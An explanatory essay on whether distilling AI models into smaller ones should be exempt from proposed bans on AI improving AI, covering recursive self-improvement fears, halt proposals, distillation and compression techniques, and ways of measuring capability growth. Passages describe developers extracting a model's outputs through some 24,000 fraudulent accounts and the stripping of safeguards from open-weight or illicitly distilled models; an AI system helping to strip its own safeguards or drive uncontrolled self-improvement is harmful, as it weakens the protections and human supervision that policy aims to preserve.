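# Should distilling AI models into smaller copies be exempt from bans on AI-trained AI?

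## Why smaller copies are a hard case for bans on AI-trained AI

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to make small, cheap models that can do much of what a large, expensive one can. In recent years, campaigners, researchers and legislators have put forward halt proposals, meaning laws or treaties that would stop AI capability from advancing beyond a set point. Some of these would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems, which, taken literally, would forbid distillation as well. The argument for exempting smaller copies starts from the observation that they seem only to move an existing capability from one model to another.

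### Models, training runs and safeguards

The models at issue are neural networks, mathematical functions built from many layers of simple connected units. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and together they determine how the model responds to any input. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a leading model's parameters are stored in a single file of several terabytes. She told the senators that anyone who steals that file has the model's capabilities without needing the team, the months of research or the money to cover the cost of training.

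Developers set a model's parameters in two broad stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model's predictions are wrong. Post-training is any training after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training process rewards the good attempts.

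The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation can cost far less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art teacher models. The fine-tuned models had already been pre-trained, so the examples do not account for all of their skill. Still, a rule based only on the FLOP of the latest training run could easily miss such a run.

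Safeguards are measures to prevent harmful use of a model. Some, such as trained refusals, are part of the model's parameters. Others, such as input and output filters and checks on account holders, are part of the software and company around the model. The difference matters when a developer publishes the parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and change the model. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model like this, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and their use of it may go unmonitored. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and customers send it requests through an interface.

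### How the word "distillation" widened

Three Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 as "knowledge distillation" and designed it for image and speech recognition. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean, one of the three and now Google's chief scientist, has said his team found it by chance while trying to improve performance without relying on a single giant image model.

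This early form relied on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities over all possible outputs. Given a photograph of a husky, for example, a teacher model might assign 80 per cent to "husky", 19 per cent to "wolf" and almost nothing to "lorry". An ordinary label would give the student only the word "husky". The soft labels also show that huskies look much like wolves and nothing like lorries, so a student trained to match all the probabilities learns more from each picture.

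Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, treats this as the traditional sense of distillation and describes three current uses of the word. Instruction distillation means fine-tuning a weaker model on prompts paired with a strong model's written answers. Reasoning distillation follows the same procedure but includes the strong model's worked reasoning. The third use is for reinforcement learning in which a strong model judges or verifies a weaker model's outputs. Toner makes a similar distinction, saying that distillation today often just means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another, a common way of producing synthetic data.

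Access partly explains the change. A company that distils its own model has the probabilities that the student model is trained to match. It can also train the student model on the teacher's inner activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to an answer, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. An outsider who uses a closed model through its public interface typically gets only text. That text is still enough for a great deal, particularly when it includes reasoning. Florian Tramèr, who studies machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, made the comparison to eWeek of a student whose mathematics book prints only the final answers and one whose book works through every step.

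Using the teacher as a judge departs further from copying. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some of the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, Claude was asked to grade answers against a marking scheme, and its grades could then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also described distillers who wanted tens of thousands of new tasks to train on, which the student would have to solve itself. In both cases the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's answers, and it is much less obvious that the teacher's skill limits how capable the student can become.

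People still use the old name despite these changes. MeriTalk reported that US security agencies also used the term "knowledge distillation" in September 2026, when they warned that Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models. The practice they described has little in common with matching an image classifier's probabilities.

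The wide sense of "distillation" is a problem for anyone drafting an exemption, because the student need not be small or a copy. A rival laboratory can use a competitor's outputs to help train its own flagship model. In that case, as Toner stressed, distillation is one part of a longer training process and cannot fully reproduce the teacher. Exempting distillation in this sense would exempt much of ordinary frontier training, which already routinely uses AI-generated text.

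The kind of distillation with the best claim to an exemption is compression distillation, which is meant to give a smaller or cheaper model a capability the teacher already has. Toner's example is the Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers something fast and inexpensive. Researchers outside the large companies have made others, such as the language model DistilBERT. Permission is a separate matter, since a company can compress its own model or an outsider can try to compress somebody else's, and either may produce a small, cheap model.

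### Why anyone would ban AI that improves AI

The fear behind these bans is of a feedback loop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements. Toner told the Senate committee that many AI researchers and chief executives think using AI in AI research could set off such a runaway process, an "intelligence explosion", and that some of the gravest fears about AI catastrophe centre on it. How likely this is remains open. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability would in theory become infinite at a finite date, is harder to reach than recent economic models had implied.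 It also finds a neglected class of growth rates that are faster than exponential but never reach that point, and growth that fast could still worry someone who fears losing control.

Proposals to deal with the danger vary in how directly they address the loop. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for 20 years. It addresses the loop directly, since one of its safety conditions is that no AIs improve other AIs. This condition is meant to keep improvement slow enough for humans to supervise.

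Legislators have mostly targeted superintelligence, the possible end result of AI training AI. MeriTalk reported that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. In Britain, Out-Law News quoted a speaker who favoured a similar ban partly because a superintelligent system would be "capable of improving itself". A milder American bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems autonomously research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development.

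Distillation fits the wording of *No AIs improving other AIs* almost perfectly. The teacher is an AI system whose outputs become the training data. An optimisation procedure adjusts the student's parameters to match those outputs, and the student can then do things it could not do before. The plan tolerates trivial help, such as a coding assistant that corrects typing errors, but supplying the whole training set is hardly trivial.

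When a reader of *A Narrow Path* complained that the condition was too onerous, one of the plan's authors replied that it covers only "found systems", which developers arrive at by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. Another reader asked whether this included nearly every useful AI system, ChatGPT among them, since an optimisation method also finds their weights. Under the author's definition, it does. The definition also does not exempt distillation, because optimisation produces both the teacher and the student.

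A developer might instead argue that human engineers do the improving and the teacher only supplies data. But that reading would also allow a laboratory to have its best model write the training material for a still better one, which is close to what the condition exists to prevent.

A ban on AI systems "autonomously" developing a successor would not obviously cover a distillation run that engineers plan and carry out themselves. Nor would a ban on superintelligence cover a small copy of a model that falls short of it. It is less clear whether the Sanders bill's pause on "advanced AI development" would cover distillation, because that depends on whether compressing an advanced model counts as developing one. The case for an explicit exemption is therefore strongest where a rule forbids AI-trained AI as such.

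### The argument for an exemption

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A compressed student can do nothing that its teacher could not already do.
2. The restrictions aim to stop capability from growing beyond what exists.
3. Making existing capability cheaper does not itself bring growth about.
4. Wider and cheaper access does no harm grave enough to justify a ban.

Therefore, restrictions on AI-trained AI should exempt compression distillation.

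The capability frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do, whatever it costs to run. The cost frontier is the most that any existing system can do at a given cost per task. Compression distillation plainly moves the cost frontier, since developers would otherwise have little reason to do it. According to premise 1, it leaves the capability frontier where it was, and according to premise 2, the restrictions are about the capability frontier. The argument also needs premise 3 because a cheap model could still be used to make a later advance by other methods. Premise 4 is about diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more people, at lower cost or on less powerful hardware. A government might have good reason to restrict diffusion even if it were certain that no frontier would move as a result.

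The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the argument some support but also shows its weaknesses. The report says distillation cannot be "directly used" to advance the state of the art because it requires an existing teacher model, though it can speed the proliferation of advanced capabilities, including those of closed models. The word "directly" does not rule out the indirect route that premise 3 denies, and proliferation is the subject of premise 4.

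Each premise is disputed. The claim that a student never outdoes its teacher may be wrong, because a student that learns from several teachers, or trains further on its own after distillation, could surpass them all. People who agree that a halt should stop growth may still disagree about whether that is its only purpose, since some also want it to keep existing dangerous capabilities from spreading. It is also unclear whether cheaper models would let laboratories run so many more experiments, or automate so much more of their work, that frontier research itself speeds up. Anthropic holds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards and so spread dangerous capabilities without protection, while Sokhansanj replies that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to that danger.

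## How a large model is compressed into a small one

Distillation trains a student model to respond like its teacher. It does not normally duplicate the teacher's parameters, so the student is a copy only in a loose sense. Over the past twenty years, developers have moved from recording the teacher's raw scores and probabilities to recording its finished text and, most recently, its ratings of text that the student wrote. The type of output they record affects the cost, the kind of access they need to the teacher, and how much of the student's skill comes from the teacher.

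### Soft labels and temperature

Researchers were training small models to imitate large ones before the technique was called "distillation". In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained models that pool their predictions. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any one of its members, but running every member for every request takes a lot of computation.

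Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on that work in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They thought the approach had been neglected because researchers equated a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a model of a different shape could have the same knowledge. They suggested treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a smaller network can also learn.

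A classifier's last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for answer i and qᵢ is its probability. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between the scores, so the probabilities become more even.

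Suppose a teacher model scores a picture of a husky 4 for "husky", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "lorry". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding takes the total slightly above 1). At T = 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the combined probability of the two wrong answers rises from 13 to 33 per cent, so they count for more in training.

Developers raise the temperature because a good teacher is often so confident in one answer that the student learns little from the probabilities of the others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. Those probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they have almost no effect on training. Caruana's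 group had avoided this problem by training the student to match the logits directly.

With soft labels, the training procedure is as follows:

1. Run the teacher on an example at the chosen temperature and store its probabilities, p.
2. Run the student on the same example at the same temperature to get its probabilities, q.
3. Measure the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it becomes large when the student gives little probability to an answer that the teacher considers likely.
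4. Adjust the student's parameters slightly to reduce the gap, then repeat with further examples.

After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues wrote the gap between teacher and student as a cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. This differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so training with either formula changes the student in the same way.

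The husky example shows what the student learns from the wrong answers. A student that scores "husky", "wolf" and "lorry" at 4, 0 and 0 recognises the husky but treats the other two as equally unlikely. At T = 2 its probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the divergence from the teacher is about 0.08. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as a score rises, is (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T for each score, or about 0.06 for "husky", −0.07 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "lorry". Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "wolf" goes up and the other two go down. An ordinary label would have pushed "wolf" and "lorry" down by the same amount, because it marks both as wrong.

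The same formula explains why developers multiply the soft-label loss by T². Dividing by T makes the gradient smaller. A high temperature also brings the teacher's and student's probabilities closer together, which reduces the gradient by roughly another factor of T. The gradient therefore shrinks approximately as 1/T². That becomes a problem when developers add a second term to the loss for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, as Hinton and colleagues recommended. A common way to write the combined loss is:

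L = α · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · (−log q*)

In the first term, p and q are the probabilities at temperature T. In the second, q* is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The number α sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when the second term had much less weight. Without the T² factor, raising the temperature from 2 to 20 would weaken the teacher's influence about a hundredfold. At very high temperatures the method is almost the same as matching logits, so the approach of Caruana's group is a special case.

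One of their experiments shows how much information the wrong answers can carry. They removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train the student. The soft labels for the other digits still included small probabilities that they were 3s, and the student correctly recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its mistakes came from a bias (a fixed offset added to a score) that was too low for the digit 3. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. They chose that correction to suit the test, which inflates the second figure but not the first. A student may therefore still learn a skill after a developer removes examples of it from the training set.

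### DistilBERT

The same mathematics works for language if each possible word counts as an answer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in words hidden from a text. When the hidden word comes after "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world".

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and software, used these probabilities to make a small general-purpose model. Their student had the same basic architecture as BERT but half as many layers, and they copied its starting parameters from every second layer of the teacher. They then trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, the same text Google had used for BERT.

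DistilBERT's training loss had three parts. One compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's soft labels. Another was BERT's original task of predicting hidden words. The third, a cosine loss, pushed the student's hidden states (the intermediate values inside the network) to point in the same direction as the teacher's. Sanh and colleagues also trained versions with one ingredient missing. The student's average benchmark score fell by only 0.31 points without the hidden-word task, compared with 2.96 without the soft labels. The largest drop, 3.69 points, came when the student started from random parameters instead of the teacher's layers. DistilBERT learned from the teacher's outputs, but it was also partly a literal copy, because it started with some of the teacher's parameters.

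DistilBERT had 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It took 410 seconds to process a set of sentence pairs on an ordinary processor, while BERT took 668. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, it averaged 77.0 against BERT's 79.5, hence the often-repeated claim that it kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance. Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 720 GPU-hours. Sanh and colleagues compared this with RoBERTa, another model in the BERT family, which needed a day on 1,024 of the same chips. The comparison shows how much computing full pre-training had come to require, but it does not measure what distillation saved, because RoBERTa was not DistilBERT's teacher.

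### Training on the teacher's text

Later language models write whole answers, and instruction distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers, using each word as an ordinary label. The student does not receive the information in the teacher's probabilities, but the developer no longer needs access to them. The two models also do not need to share an architecture or a vocabulary.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap this could be. The Stanford researchers began with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They used these as examples to prompt the teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from the GPT-3.5 family, to write both new instructions and their answers. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500 in OpenAI fees.

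The researchers chose LLaMA 7B as the student model. Meta had already pre-trained this language model, which has 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on the 52,000 examples took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the five students on the team judged Alpaca and its teacher to be about equally good.

Alpaca's cost of less than $600 does not include what Meta spent on pre-training LLaMA, and Taori and colleagues named a strong pre-trained model as one of the two things they needed. Alpaca's knowledge of language and the world came mainly from Meta's training run, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 supplied examples of how to follow instructions. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short ones. The researchers ruled out commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs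 to develop competing models.

Reasoning distillation uses much longer texts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1, a large model that works through problems at length before answering, and six smaller students. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software could check, such as those in mathematics and programming, while the students learned only from written examples.

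DeepSeek gathered about 600,000 of those examples by having a model attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts. It also discarded reasoning that was hard to read, such as passages that mixed languages. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. The final set had 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in programming. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. According to eWeek, such written reasoning does not necessarily describe accurately what a model computes internally.

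It is not entirely clear which model was the teacher. One of DeepSeek's appendices attributes the examples to R1. A more detailed account traces the reasoning examples to an unfinished version of R1, saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning, and much of the rest to the data and outputs of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then used the same examples to train R1 itself, so an inspector who saw only the dataset could not have told whether its owner was making a flagship model or a set of small copies.

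The students started as existing open-weight models. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained each model on the examples two or three times. DeepSeek left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do by itself, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning could improve the students substantially.

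DeepSeek estimated that creating the dataset cost about $10,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. At the same rate, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, cost $202,000. Neither figure includes pre-training, and the $10,000 also excludes fine-tuning the students. To test whether a small model needs a teacher, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a large run of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. The distilled model of the same size did better on every benchmark in the comparison.

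### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on its teacher's writing can make compounding errors when it generates text itself. Language models produce one token at a time, and each prediction depends on the text so far. That text comes from the teacher during training but from the student in use, so an early mistake can leave the student continuing from text unlike any it was trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely.

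In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by training the student on its own answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates its own probabilities for every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student writes new answers as it improves, so the feedback applies to the mistakes it currently makes. This is still distillation, even though the student writes the text, because the teacher's probabilities are the training target.

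Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares two kinds of distillation to ways of learning chess. Training a small model on a large model's outputs is like having a novice watch a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions the novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is more like having a teacher grade every move the novice makes.

Developers often use the reverse KL divergence for this. They estimate it by taking each token the student wrote and subtracting the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token from the logarithm of the student's. Suppose a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54, and it gave "54" a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gave it 0.01. The penalty is log(0.6) − log(0.01), or about 4.1. If both models had given the token a probability of 0.6, the penalty would be zero. Reinforcement learning, by comparison, often gives a single score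 for the whole answer, which does not show where the mistake was.

The direction of the divergence matters when the student is too small to match everything the teacher does. The ordinary, forward version penalises the student for giving low probability to any answer that the teacher gives high probability. A small student may then spread its probability too widely and write things that the teacher would almost never write. The reverse version penalises the student for writing what the teacher gives low probability, so the student tends to settle on fewer, safer answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

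The researchers tested the method with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged across the students, the gains from on-policy training were 2.1 times those from earlier distillation methods for summarization, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. The students had already had supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher's feedback is of little use on an answer that makes no sense.

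The method has spread largely because it is cheap. *On-Policy Distillation: A Tutorial*, from a personal website, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 used it to match the competition-mathematics results of its own reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the cost, and that Thinking Machines Lab found savings of 50 to 100 times in its own setting. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines Lab result as independent confirmation that the Qwen3 recipe is efficient. These savings depend on already having a capable teacher, which someone had to pay to train.

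The feedback can also become less useful later in an answer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes giving more weight to early tokens and less to later ones where the student and teacher differ greatly. With this change, students learned faster and scored 6.9 points higher on a 2025 mathematics competition.

The standard method would be hard for an outsider to use on a closed model, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write. Anyone with the hardware can get these probabilities from an open-weight model. A customer of a closed model can still ask it to grade an answer, as in the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, but a grade gives far less detail than a probability for every token.

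In on-policy distillation, the student is not always smaller than the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) calls the case where it is "strong-to-weak distillation" and tests it with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and students of 1.7 and 4 billion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a small teacher and a larger student. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), written by the developers of an open training tool, describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters served as both teacher and student. The student learned to reason more briefly without losing performance, but stayed the same size. An exemption for on-policy distillation as such would cover all three cases.

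The LMSYS tool also lets developers combine the teacher's feedback with reinforcement learning rewards, an option Agarwal and colleagues described in 2023. If those rewards come from a source other than the teacher, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct, the student can learn things the teacher did not supply.

### What developers say about their cheaper models

Distillation is now routine in industry. Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* calls it a staple for compressing models and running them on devices with limited resources. According to eWeek, Nvidia used it to help train its Llama Nemotron models. In a letter about open-weight AI, more than 60 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation", which covers much more than making small copies.

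The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a production process in which distillation was one of several training stages. The developers wanted a 1.8-billion-parameter translation model to perform more like their 7-billion-parameter model. They first gave the small model further pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but it still performed worse, which they attributed to its size. They then used on-policy distillation, with the larger model as the teacher, the reverse KL divergence as the loss, and about 1 million text samples covering 33 languages. After that, they trained the small model with reinforcement learning.

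Other developers also appear to be shifting towards on-policy distillation or closely related methods. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite as evidence public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, three recent Chinese models or model families. They say the approach complements reinforcement learning and training on the teacher's text without replacing either.

A low price does not show that a model was distilled, because a developer can also lower its price by training a small model from scratch, storing its parameters less precisely, running it on more efficient hardware or accepting a lower profit. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI had cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna by up to 80 per cent within weeks of launching them, but the cut by itself is not evidence of how OpenAI trained either model. Outsiders have to guess how a model was made unless its developer explains,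 so a regulator applying an exemption would need to see records of the training run.

### Quantization and pruning

Developers can also shrink a model without training it on anything that an AI wrote. One method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer binary digits, or bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest of these, usually after rescaling the parameters in small groups. The rounding makes the model less precise, but the smaller model can often run faster.

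Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. These may be single connections or larger components such as attention heads, which help a language model work out which other words matter to the one it is processing. Sanh and colleagues cite research showing that developers could remove some attention heads from a trained model without significantly reducing its performance, and that some layers needed only one. *Deep Compression* (2016), by Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally, combines pruning with quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. It also uses Huffman coding, which saves space by giving the shortest codes to the most common values.

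Developers may still run data through the model to decide what to round or remove, or train it a little more afterwards to restore lost performance. Human-written text is enough for both. A rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would therefore cover distillation but probably not quantization or pruning. All three can make an existing capability cheaper to use, so lower cost alone does not explain why a ban should cover only distillation.

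Distillation can shrink a model much further than quantization or pruning can. Quantizing weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and heavy pruning eventually damages the network. R1 has 671 billion parameters and its smallest distilled student has 1.5 billion, more than 400 times fewer, although that student is also much less capable.

Developers often combine these methods. Sanh and colleagues started DistilBERT by keeping every second layer of BERT, which is close to pruning, and noted that quantization could shrink the phone version further. A developer can also quantize a model and then repair it by distillation, training it to match the original's outputs. The result has as many parameters as its teacher and takes up less space, but a literal ban on AI-trained AI would allow the quantization and forbid the distillation.

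## What counts as transfer and what counts as growth

Distillation makes the student more capable, which is why developers use it. Whether this counts as growth depends on the baseline, which could be the teacher, the student before distillation, or the best model already available at the same cost.

### Three baselines

The three comparisons can give very different results for the same model, as with the 32-billion-parameter student in *DeepSeek-R1*. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition of 30 problems, the student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a single attempt, about 7 points less than the 79.8 per cent its teacher, R1, solved. The same Qwen base model reached only 47.0 per cent with reinforcement learning alone, so distillation probably raised the student at least 25 points above its starting point. QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing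 model with the same number of parameters and a similar running cost, scored 50.0 per cent, more than 22 points below the student.

Premise 1 of the argument for an exemption concerns only the comparison with the teacher, which shows whether any new task became possible. If a rule that no AI may improve another AI is read literally, the baseline is the student before distillation, so the rule covers distillation. The baseline that matters to users, and to anyone worried about who might use the model, is the best model at the same cost. Two people can agree on every score above and still disagree about whether capability grew if one compares the student with its teacher and the other compares it with the student before distillation.

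### A strict test for transfer

On a strict definition, distillation is pure transfer if the teacher reliably completes every task that the student reliably completes. Let R(m, p) be the probability that model m succeeds at task p in one attempt, and let r be the threshold for "reliably", say 0.9. With S for the student and T for the teacher, the test is:

for every task p, if R(S, p) ≥ r, then R(T, p) ≥ r.

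The threshold matters because models often succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Grok model completed 20 tasks at least once, a Gemini model 19 and a Claude Opus model 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, Grok one and Gemini none. If Opus had been Gemini's student, it would have failed the strict test on those six tasks, even though it completed fewer tasks than Gemini when any success counts.

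Chance can also produce apparent failures. Suppose two identical models each succeed 90 per cent of the time on each of 100 tasks, and an evaluator counts a model as reliable on a task only if it succeeds in all eight attempts. Each model will pass about 43 tasks, and on about 25 tasks the first will pass and the second will not. An evaluator would need many more attempts, or a margin for error, before concluding that a student had overtaken its teacher.

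Average scores are easier to measure but cannot settle the question, because a student with a lower average than its teacher may still do better on particular tasks. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a related issue in competitive programming. Models released after September 2024 solved roughly 25 per cent of the hardest problems, while their results on easy and medium problems predicted roughly 18 per cent.

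The strict test has two weaknesses. It ignores everything below the threshold, so a student that succeeds 80 per cent of the time where its teacher succeeds 10 per cent still passes. A student can also fail because of skills it had before distillation. A Llama model may have learned facts in Meta's pre-training that R1 never learned, and it will fail the test on those facts regardless of what distillation from R1 adds. A fairer version would count only tasks that neither the teacher nor the student before distillation could reliably complete.

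### How the cost frontier can move alone

The capability frontier is the set of tasks that at least one existing model completes reliably, regardless of cost. The cost frontier at budget b is the subset that at least one existing model completes reliably for b or less.

Suppose a teacher reliably completes tasks A, B and C at $1 each, and no other model exists. A developer distils it into a student that reliably completes A and B at $0.05 each. The capability frontier is still A, B and C, but a budget of $0.10, which previously covered no tasks, now covers A and B. Any student that passes the strict test leaves the capability frontier unchanged, because it completes no task that the teacher can't, though it may complete some for less. A student that fails the test may also leave the frontier unchanged, because a third model may already complete the task that the teacher can't.

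Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, approach the cost frontier from the other side. They fix the task and look for the lowest price of a correct answer. For a single model, that price is

v = C / R,

where C is the cost of one attempt and R is the success rate, because a model needs 1/R independent attempts on average to succeed once. The frontier is the lowest v among all available models. A new model can lower this price or leave it alone, but cannot raise it. If no model ever succeeds, the price is infinite. A fall from infinite to finite means that a model has done something for the first time, while a fall from one finite price to another only makes an existing ability cheaper. For difficult quantitative problems, the lowest price roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

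### Twenty cheap attempts

Price complicates the comparison between teacher and student, because the same money buys more attempts from a cheaper model. Suppose a teacher solves a task 60 per cent of the time at $1 an attempt, and its student solves it 20 per cent of the time at $0.05. For $1, a user can buy one attempt from the teacher or 20 from the student. If the attempts are independent and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, the student fails only when all 20 attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, so $1 spent on the student solves the task about 99 per cent of the time. Erol and colleagues measure the expected cost of a correct answer, which here is $1.67 for the teacher and $0.25 for the student.

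The teacher can use the checker too. The chance that at least one of five teacher attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, also about 99 per cent, and the five attempts cost $5. The student therefore achieves the same reliability at a fifth of the price.

Something like this happens in practice, though the gain is smaller. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a cheap DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that models must repair. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them in one attempt and 29.62 per cent within five. If every attempt at every fault had independently had a 15.9 per cent chance of success, five attempts would have fixed about 58 per cent. Single attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, fixed 24.0 and 26.7 per cent. The five DeepSeek attempts cost $10.80 across the whole benchmark, compared with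 $39 for GPT-4o's single attempt and $51 for Claude's. The DeepSeek model was not a known student of either, but the same cost comparison applies to a cheap student and its teacher.

The shortfall arises mainly because a success rate is usually an average over tasks of very different difficulty. A model with a 20 per cent average might solve one task in five every time and the others never, in which case 20 attempts are no better than one. In less extreme cases, extra attempts help, but less than they would if all the tasks were equally hard for the model. Results of repeated attempts are correlated across a set of tasks because a failure suggests that the task is one of the harder ones for that model, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too.

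*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this correlation in records from the same experiments by Brown and colleagues. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on mathematics problems. A correlation of 0 would mean that attempts were independent, and 1 would mean that a model always succeeded or always failed on a given problem. In a separate set of records, repeated attempts at any one problem were very nearly independent. The 99 per cent figure is therefore reasonable for a single task on which the student has a 20 per cent chance each time, but far too high for a student that averages 20 per cent over a varied set of tasks.

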